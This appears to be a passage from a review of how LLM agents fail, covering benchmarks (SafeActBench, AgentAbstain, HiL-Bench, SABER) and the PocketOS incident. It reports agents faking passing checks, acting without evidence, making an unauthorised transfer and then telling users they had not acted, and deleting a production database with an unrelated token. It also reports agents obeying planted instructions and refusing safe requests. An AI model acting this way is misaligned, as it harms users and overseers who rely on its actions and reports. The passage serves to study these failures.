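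The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a related problem called specification drift, in which an agent guides its work by an imperfect measure, such as its own rating of its progress, and may improve that measure while moving away from the real goal. Some of the runs that Rahman and colleagues read fit this description. The agents wrote placeholder solutions or faked a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

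After several failed calls, a refund agent could make a similar substitution and look for any charge the payment system will accept. The 65 actions are a poor guide to how often this happens, because the two models that judged the runs disagreed most about safety. Rahman and colleagues also counted harmful actions, and some of these may have been misjudgments by an agent that still had the right goal.

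### Settling early on one interpretation

An agent can also go wrong in its first few steps by choosing one interpretation and reading everything afterward according to it. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which an agent identified the wrong entity early on and, after 42 search results had piled up, could no longer find the mistake.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of settling inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared its internal activity at the fourth step across the ten runs. When that activity was more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length ($r = -0.35$). They found the same pattern in two other models and on a second set of questions.

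Much of the pattern arose because runs that had retrieved similar text had similar internal activity and behaved similarly afterward. When the researchers controlled for the retrieved text, the correlation in Llama largely disappeared. It was also absent on the harder questions.

Settling was not in itself a failure, since an agent that settles early on the right interpretation saves time. The average similarity was 0.90 on questions the model usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it usually repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Mehta and Datta call a commitment premature only if it prevents the agent from gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course. Their experiment didn't directly observe whether this happened.

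They also tested a prompt that told the agent to commit to a strategy. Run length varied 28% less with this prompt than with filler text of the same length, but accuracy was no higher. Compared with the ordinary agent, run length varied 15% less, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that they are right, because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose the billing system lists the newest charge first, and a customer complains about "the second charge", meaning the newer one. Ten runs might all choose the older charge because it is second in the list.

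### What helps

The most direct way to preserve a limit is to store it outside the summary. In the email experiment, repeating the limit in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. Some summaries still described the task as deleting emails, which may explain the remaining failures.

Wang and colleagues then had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any limits into a separate list, which they attached to the summary. The list captured 90–95% of the limits, while the summaries alone kept 1–12%. In test questions with two possible actions, models chose the permitted one 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is close to guessing. *Governance Decay* proposes a similar method called constraint pinning.

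The list draws only on what users write, so an attacker can't add to it by planting text in a tool result. It would also miss a refund limit that the agent had read in a company policy, so the harness would have to add such rules separately. The agent may not obey a limit even if it stays in the context.

Salle and colleagues saved the agent's full history to a file and included the file's location in each summary. This did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

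Short, selective notes worked better. Zhu and colleagues gave agents one tool for recording their plan and the facts they had verified, and another for clearing the context and restarting with only those notes. With Claude Sonnet 4 and no extra training, accuracy on 150 BrowseComp questions rose from 22.7% to 30.7%, a gain of 12 correct answers. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, it rose from 60.2% to 65.0%.

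Weaker models benefited less. Qwen3-8B scored 19.4% on GAIA without the tools and 20.4% with them. Training raised the score to 42.8%, but the training examples also taught the model how to do research, so not all of the gain came from the notes. The trained model cleared its context only about once in five runs. It used about an eighth as much input text as the ordinary agent, partly because it stopped searching for information it already had.

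A fresh context removes misleading text, but it also removes history that an agent might need to repair a mistake. If the agent has recorded "C1 is the duplicate" as a verified fact, the reset will keep that note but may remove the evidence against it. Storing the source with each note would help the agent check the fact again. Sinha and colleagues got longer accurate runs by showing models only the most recent turns, but in their task the latest total contained everything the model needed from earlier turns.

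Asking the model to check its own work is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but then filled their context sooner and did worse. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

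Lessons saved from one run can help in the next. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave agents 185 tasks they had previously failed. With saved lessons, the agents solved 18.9% of these tasks three times in a row, compared with 9.7% when they retried without them. They still failed most of the tasks at least once, and saved lessons don't stop an agent from drifting the first time.

Within a single run, the evidence is strongest for outside feedback, which often helped software agents recover from mistakes they had overlooked. A refund agent can get similar feedback by rereading C2's record and comparing it with the planned refund, but it has to do this before sending the money to prevent a wrong payment.

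## Why do agents act before they have checked?

Rereading C2's record takes one call, but agents often send the money without making it. A premature action is a consequential action that an agent takes before it has established the evidence the action requires. Lin and colleagues define a supported action as the opposite:

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a,$$

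where $R(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ depends on. For the refund, the agent has to establish for C2 itself that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund now and that the amount is right. As in the earlier example of an agent that never opened C2, a refund can turn out to be correct and still be unsupported.

### How SafeActBench works

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench to measure how often agents act without support. Its 656 invented cases follow five protocols and cover six areas, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. The agent sees the task and its tools, but not the list of facts it has to establish. The last column gives the range of success rates across ten combinations of model and harness.

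| Protocol | Cases | What the agent has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgment | 86 | Say whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Find out why it should not act, then stop | 34.3–72.6% |
| Single action | 131 | Establish the evidence, then take one correct action | 31.3–61.1% |
| Chain of actions | 132 | Take several actions in order, using earlier results | 12.1–65.2% |
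| Branching workflow | 132 | Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 34.1–65.9% |

Each of five models ran in a harness associated with its family, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5, and in a shared harness that follows the ReAct pattern. Every pair of model and harness attempted every case three times.

A program scored the runs, with no language model as judge. It recorded which tool result established each fact about each item, and compared this record with the case's requirements when the agent tried to act. It also checked that the agent used the right tool, target and arguments. Agents could gather the same evidence in different ways. Reviewers examined 300 of the program's verdicts on whether an action was supported and disagreed with five.

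The best pair of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2% of all cases, and the worst, GLM-5.2 in the ZCode harness, succeeded in 37.7%. Not all of the failures were dangerous. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to assess a request to backdate a refund when the proof of cancellation was unavailable. It made both required lookups and issued no refund, but it failed because it reported the request as blocked instead of deferred.

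### How often agents acted too early

In the single-action cases, agents acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act. Agents that completed the investigation first usually succeeded.

| Model | Acted too early: own harness | Acted too early: shared harness | Success after full investigation: own harness | Success after full investigation: shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
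| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 43.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 50.4% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 39.1% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 37.0% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 46.3% | 97.7% | 93.2% |

The high success rates suggest that agents rarely have trouble making the final call correctly. But these rates may overstate how much a complete investigation helps, because the cases in which an agent finished investigating may also have been easier.

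An agent can make most of the required lookups and still act early this often. The single-action cases required about 6.5 lookups on average. If an agent made each required lookup 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would still miss at least one in about 37% of cases.

In tasks that chained several actions, between 12% and 80% of runs reached an action with a required fact still missing. Some agents also completed only part of the work or passed the wrong value to a later step. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly carried an identifier from one action into the next, but entered a change request number instead of the service name in another field of the same call.

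### Judging an action and carrying it out

Agents did far better when they only had to judge an action. Lin and colleagues gave three of the pairs the same 100 single-action cases in two forms. In the static form, the agent received all the evidence and a valid proposed action, and judged whether to allow it. In the interactive form, it had to gather the evidence, then construct and submit the action.

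| Model and harness | Static judgment | Interactive run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shared harness | 95% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, shared harness | 97% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99% | 33% |

The right answer to every static question was "allow", so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore added 24 proposed actions that each contained an error, and all three pairs rejected all 24.

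In a more balanced comparison, a third of the proposed actions deserved approval, a third contained an error, and a third lacked a decisive record. This time, the agent received the proposed action in both forms, but it still had to gather the evidence in the interactive form. The gap shrank to between 5 and 22 percentage points for five of the six pairs with complete data, though the 22-point gap was partly due to answers in an invalid format. The sixth pair, GLM-5.2 in the shared harness, did 10 points better in the interactive form.

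Having to look up evidence is therefore unlikely to explain all of the larger gap. A specific proposal may help an agent work out what to check. The scoring was also more lenient because the agent only had to reach the right decision, which it could do without finishing the investigation. Either way, a model that correctly answers "should I refund C2?" when given the records may still refund C2 without opening them.

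### When the decisive record is missing

Lin and colleagues tested how much agents depend on evidence by making one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases. Three models, each in its own harness, acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 22 cases, the researchers instead changed a record so that it ruled out the action, and the models acted 55 to 70 points less often.

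They then kept the record unavailable and changed what else the agent saw. The table shows how many of the 43 runs ended in an action.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Also a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Also a package of the relevant tool responses | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Also a claim by the requester that the record is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

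The warning made no clear difference. The effect of the requester's claim is surprising, because one would expect reassurance to make an agent more willing to act. Perhaps the claim drew the agent's attention to the missing record, or made the agent suspicious because it conflicted with what the tool returned. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Adding irrelevant records led agents to make about one more lookup per run but did not clearly reduce how often they acted. Extra searching is therefore not a reliable sign of caution.

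In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action despite the missing record, the agent called the tool that should have supplied it. This doesn't show that the agent asked for that exact record or called the tool before acting. The agent may have overlooked the gap, judged it unimportant or assumed that the record would have been fine. Lin and colleagues observed only calls and results, so they could not tell which.

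As a possible remedy, the researchers had agents list the open questions, cite a lookup for each answer and run a format check before submitting anything. On single actions, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 52.7% to 74.0% and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 58.8% to 78.6%, while GLM-5.2's fell from 32.1% to 27.5%. On branching workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 64.4% to 32.6%, and Claude Opus 5's from 65.9% to 39.4%. A second version, which collected much of the evidence automatically, raised overall success for all ten pairs, though by one point or less for seven of them.

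Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the newest models in the study. Nobody seems to have published SafeActBench results for newer models, so the early-action rates may be out of date for the best current agents.

### Seeing a reason to stop and acting anyway

An agent can fail to stop because it never found the problem, or because it found the problem and continued. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which is more common, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a failed tool, so that the agent should complete only one of them. It passes the pair only if it completes that task and explicitly declines or asks for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

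The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of task pairs, each made up of one task to complete and one to decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was essentially tied at 59.4%. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Doing well at completing a task did not make a model more likely to decline the other task in the pair.

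In some tasks, agents could learn the reason to stop only from a tool's result. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that result. Too little searching therefore can't explain most of these failures. As with the corrupted tools and the broken search tool, the model had received the information but did not act on it.

Other agents acted first and found the problem afterward. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, but then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user it had not.

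Agents were no more careful when they were about to change something. They correctly declined 58.5% of tasks with consequential actions and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. In decision theory, another lookup is worth more when a mistake would do more harm, but the agents showed no sign of adjusting for this.

The type of problem mattered more. Models passed 67% of pairs in which the agent lacked a tool it needed, but only 28% of pairs in which two sources conflicted. A refund agent may therefore stop if it has no refund tool, but still issue a refund when the billing system and the order records conflict on C2.

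### Asking for help

Sometimes the missing fact is not in any tool, and the agent has to ask a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent could ask questions, and a language model standing in for a colleague answered only those that targeted one of the gaps.

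The table shows the results for the database tasks. An agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
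| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask, compared with 67–85% when it had all the information.

The study's design makes the drop steeper, because an agent passed a task only if it resolved every gap. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all of them in about 15% of attempts at an average task. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing, whereas in ordinary work a guess is often right. The share of gaps that each model asked about measures its judgment better than the share of tasks it solved.

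Agents can't ask all their questions at the start, either. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and no way to inspect the database, its questions covered 11% of the gaps. It had to start work before it could discover most of what was missing.

A language model classified the failed runs and found different problems in different models. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and worked from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the problem more often, but in 45% of the failures classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and still submitted an answer. More reminders to look for gaps might help the GPT models, but Claude would also need to act on the gaps it detected.

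Trinh and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers usually reward models for completing tasks and for giving answers that people prefer, and neither reward penalises a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. To test whether different training could help, they gave Qwen3-32B a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. These results show that a different reward can reduce the problem in a fairly small model, but they don't prove that the usual rewards caused it.

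### Refusing or stopping without good reason

An agent that never acts would avoid every premature action, but it would also never refund a customer who was charged twice. On average, the models in *AgentAbstain* failed about one in five of the tasks they should have completed.

Agents that act too early less often can also fail to act more often. In SafeActBench's single-action cases, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of all runs in ZCode and 29% in the shared harness. But the share of runs in which it took no action rose from 1% to 37%, so it failed about as often in both. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's harness to OpenClaw, it declined 92.2% of the tasks it should have declined, up from 79.0%, but completed 69.5% of those it should have completed, down from 76.1%. The company hosting the model also changed, so the harness may not be the only cause.

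An agent can be right not to act and still not have checked whether it should. In cases where the agent was supposed to investigate and then take no action, between 21.7% and 62.9% of runs took no action but skipped the required investigation. An agent that refuses a refund without checking would refuse it just as readily when the charge really was a duplicate.

Some agents also stop without telling anyone. In 17.8% of the runs in *AgentAbstain* where stopping was right, the agent took no harmful action but gave the user no clear sign that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, but counting it as a success would raise the best model's score to 74.7%. When an agent is handling a refund, stopping silently is safer than making a wrong payment, but it leaves the customer waiting and no employee knows to take over.

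Asking too often has costs as well. About three in four of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on programming tasks did not target a gap. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the share of useful questions, $P$, with the share of gaps the agent asked about, $R$:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which only 8% are useful, scores 14.5%. The low score discourages agents from asking about everything. However, the formula gives missed gaps and needless questions the same weight, and a company may accept several needless questions to avoid one wrong refund.

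### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence:

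1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, a string that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
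4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

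To justify the deletion, the agent needed to confirm at least that only the staging environment used the volume and that somebody wanted it deleted. Crane's account mentions no lookup that confirmed either. The deletion would still have been unjustified if the volume had held only test data, though it would have done little harm. The coding agent that cleared a full disk and destroyed the only copy of a weeks-long experiment made a similar mistake.

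Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the command and says the token gave access to everything in the account. At the time, a deletion made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but one sent through the API took effect immediately.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists limit access to a workspace, project or environment, but not to a job such as managing domains. Still, a token limited to staging should have protected the production volume.

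Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane, writing before the recovery, quotes a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

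### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) took this to mean that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong.

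The agent's reply is weak evidence that it guessed. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier action, the model writes a new text based on its context, which here included the user's angry question. It can compare its earlier calls with its instructions and correctly point out a missing check. But a later explanation can't confirm that it had guessed, because that claim is about its reasoning before the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that came from the chatbot.

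In its confession, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a system for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. The instruction suggests that the agent should have been careful, but it did not explicitly forbid this deletion.

Agents can also misreport their own actions. In June, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, reported tests of three agents that found mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did.

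Both Crane and Railway published the command, so it is much better established than the token's origin and the credential mismatch, which rest mainly on Crane's account. His post doesn't include the calls that came before the deletion. Those calls could show whether the agent ever looked up the volume.

The damage had causes besides the agent. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). That account mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

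## How do these failures differ from a chatbot's wrong answer?

People delete the wrong volume too, but someone who only gets advice from a chatbot can check it before running the command. "Chatbot" here means a language model that answers in text and has no tools. (Many products sold as chatbots now search the web, which makes them agents that only read.)

Suppose a clerk pastes charges C1 and C2 into a chatbot and asks whether C2 is a duplicate. The chatbot wrongly says yes. The clerk still has to open the billing system to issue the refund, and may notice there that the charges belong to different orders. An agent that makes the same mistake can issue the refund itself, before anyone looks at the charges in the billing system.

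| | Chatbot's wrong answer | Agent's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evidence | The user, who decides what to paste in | Mostly the model, one call at a time |
| Whether an error persists | In the conversation, where the user can correct it | In the context and in outside records, often through many steps |
| Whether a person reads the output first | Usually | Often not |
| What one failure can cost | Whatever the reader does because of it | Whatever the agent's tools and permissions allow |
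| What an investigator must inspect | The answer | The trajectory and the systems it changed |

### Finding the evidence

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) took school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a standard test, and made the agent search for the facts needed to answer them. They turned each fact into a document and put about 32,000 of these documents into one database. The agent saw only the question and had two search tools. One returned the five documents closest to a query, and the other fetched the next five.

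The arithmetic was easy, since Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had solved when given the right documents.

| Model | Correct answers | Average tool calls | Runs that found every relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

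When GPT-5 had to search for the documents, it scored about 33 percentage points lower than when it had them in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 80 points lower. Some of the problems may have been faulty, since 12% of them were not solved by any model. If all of those were impossible, the part of GPT-5's drop due to the model itself would be closer to 21 points. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may search better. SafeActBench found a similar gap between judging a refund and carrying one out.

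Accuracy rose only slightly when Zhu and colleagues told three open models to continue whenever they tried to stop, so searching too little doesn't seem to fully explain the weaker models' results in the table. Accuracy was more closely related to how often a model returned to a topic after searching elsewhere. This is only a correlation, and a model may return to a topic because it has already worked out what is missing. Extra tools, including one for repeating an earlier line of search, mostly raised accuracy in four models, but for two of them an instruction to think more worked about as well.

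### Carrying a mistake forward

A chatbot's mistakes can persist too, because its earlier replies stay in the context. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems into pieces. One example starts with the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he makes per hour, the number he wants and the number that melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so it had several chances.

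Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers.

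Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the good runs with the bad ones. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = S_{90}, \qquad U = S_{90} - S_{10}.$$

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but much less consistently. The measures exaggerate this contrast somewhat. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that drops from ten successes in ten attempts to six still has an aptitude of 100, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

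Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3-14B lost the most, 22.4. The researchers also replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again, to find out how much the models' own replies contributed to the loss.

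Deleting the model's earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 51% of the failures into successes but also 15% of the successes into failures. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since repeated runs of the same edit sometimes gave different results. Deleting the replies helped when the task was to write calls to other software and hurt when it was to write a program. A harness that discards all of a model's earlier replies can evidently lose useful work along with the mistakes.

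Search doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) added a document search to every turn and tested ten models on questions that required several facts. Spreading a question over a conversation lowered answer quality by 11.7% and raised unreliability by 47%. Part of the loss came from worse searches, because rewording the questions changed which documents were retrieved. But even when both versions retrieved all the supporting passages, the conversational one scored 11.6 points lower.

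Training may help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% and then trained the models to recover 75–100% of it, but the smallest model got worse at answering complete questions.

None of these experiments gave the model a way to change anything, so they show that persistent mistakes are not unique to agents. But a chatbot's user reads each reply and can correct a mistake right away by saying "no, the newer charge". An agent may make twenty calls between two messages from the user, and errors compound over those calls. Its mistakes can also end up in records outside its context. If the agent wrongly marks C1 as refunded, the next agent or clerk to open the account will read that as a fact.

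### Acting before anyone reads

A chatbot's wrong answer about the dose of a medicine, for example, can do serious harm if the reader trusts it. But the reader has a chance to doubt the answer, and often has to act before any harm follows. An agent can do as much damage as its tools and credentials permit, as in the PocketOS deletion.

Requiring a person's approval lets someone check an agent's action before it happens, much as a reader can check a chatbot's answer, but the approval request may contain too little information for a proper check. A request to approve "refund C2, $49.99" looks the same whether or not the agent ever opened C2.

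Many safety tests for chatbots measure whether a model refuses a harmful request. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, ran 13 models on such tests and then had them work as coding agents in 716 sandboxed software projects, where commands had lasting effects. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.6 responded unsafely 0.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did. In the software projects, Claude Opus 4.6 did something harmful in 54.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 63.9%, leaving out runs in which the agent only failed or refused without good reason.

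| Source of the danger | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in project files or tool results | 289 | 43.7% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| An ordinary request that allows a risky shortcut | 186 | 60.2% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| A request that the project's own files show to be unsafe | 241 | 63.1% | 66.5% | 82.5% |

The shortcut tasks involve no attacker. An agent may fix a permission error by giving every user full access to every file, or reset a whole database when a small change would do. Because the request is legitimate, refusing doesn't solve the problem, and Hu and colleagues count a refusal as a failure if the agent had a safe way to do the work. In the third group, the agent has to notice something like a configuration file showing that the database is in production. Resetting a database is routine in development but can be a disaster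 in production, so a test that gives the model only the request can't show whether it would behave safely.

The results show that success on HarmBench doesn't ensure success on SABER. They don't show that a model becomes more dangerous when it can act, because the two tests use different requests. Some of the success on HarmBench also came from refusing too much. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with only 32.2% of the safe requests in XSTest, which can look unsafe.

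Every task in SABER contains a hazard, so its rates don't estimate everyday harm. They may also be somewhat high, because a language model could add violations to those that fixed rules had found but could not remove any. The choice of harness doesn't seem to explain the rates, since the average was between 68% and 71% in three different harnesses on a sample of 100 tasks.

### Where the evidence of a failure is

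A reviewer can check a chatbot's answer by comparing it with the facts, but an agent's final message can be accurate and still give almost no evidence of what the agent did. In 9.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs in SABER, the agent recognised the danger and refused to continue only after causing harm. A reviewer who read just the last message could easily record such a run as a safe refusal. Hu and colleagues instead examined the commands, their outputs and the changes to files, permissions and data.

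A reviewer who reads the commands one at a time can also miss the problem. When the danger came from planted instructions, 23% of runs involved harm that arose from several steps together. For example, copying a file of passwords into a temporary folder may be harmless, and so may uploading that folder, but an agent that does both can expose the passwords.

A correct result can also hide a faulty search, as when the agent refunded C2 without opening it. In *GSM-Agent*, GPT-5 answered 67% of the problems correctly but found every relevant document in only 52% of runs. So in at least 15% of runs, it gave the right answer without finding all the evidence. It may have guessed well, or the missing documents may not have mattered.

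### What tests of guessing measure

Single-turn tests measure one cause of both kinds of failure, which is answering without knowing. The largest current effort comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, it has 3,000 questions, and models get one attempt at each without tools. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

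$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. In late 2026, it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guessed far more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

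A model with a high rate can still get most questions right, because the rate $h$ applies only to the questions it doesn't get right. If it gets a share $a$ of all questions right, it gets $(1-a)h$ of them wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would be more useful for a quiz, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be the better choice where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

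The rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and, a few hours later, 2%. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% above.

These tests leave out most of what an agent does. A model that lacks a fact can do well on AA-Omniscience by admitting it, but a refund agent should look the fact up, then judge whether the result is current and concerns the right charge. The test doesn't measure whether a model knows when to stop searching, and a wrong answer on it doesn't move money. A low hallucination rate is still a good sign, since an agent that readily admits ignorance may be more willing to stop before a payment, but only a test with actions can show whether it does. Artificial Analysis runs such tests separately. In one, agents attempt 657 tasks in simulated business software and score zero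 on any task where they break something they should have left alone.

### What the two have in common

Agents and chatbots run on the same models, and both can be more confident in a false claim than the evidence supports. A chatbot may state that two equal charges are always duplicates, while an agent may act on the same error.

Tools also correct many errors that a chatbot would make. In Handa and Azad's experiment, models that answered from memory scored 23.0 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer. With a search tool, they scored 36 to 51, depending on the search method. The least effective combination, with the question spread over several turns, still scored 30.0. The harness ran these searches automatically, so the gain doesn't depend on the model's skill in choosing them.

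A tool can also turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, as the experiments with corrupted search results showed. But in ordinary business tasks, the model usually has no right answer before it uses a tool. A chatbot without the records can only guess or decline to answer, while an agent can open the orders behind both charges and compare them.

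## How is an agent's reliability measured?

An agent that can look up the right records before acting won't necessarily do so every time. To measure its reliability, testers run it on the same task repeatedly and count the successes. From these counts they estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed.

pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. It is misleading for refunds, because nobody can pay a customer eight times and keep the best payment. A high pass^8 means that eight customers with the same problem would probably all get the right result.

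### Two agents with the same average

The two refund agents described earlier are both right 90% of the time. The predictable agent always fails on foreign charges, which make up a tenth of its tasks, while the erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing each task.

| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
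| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

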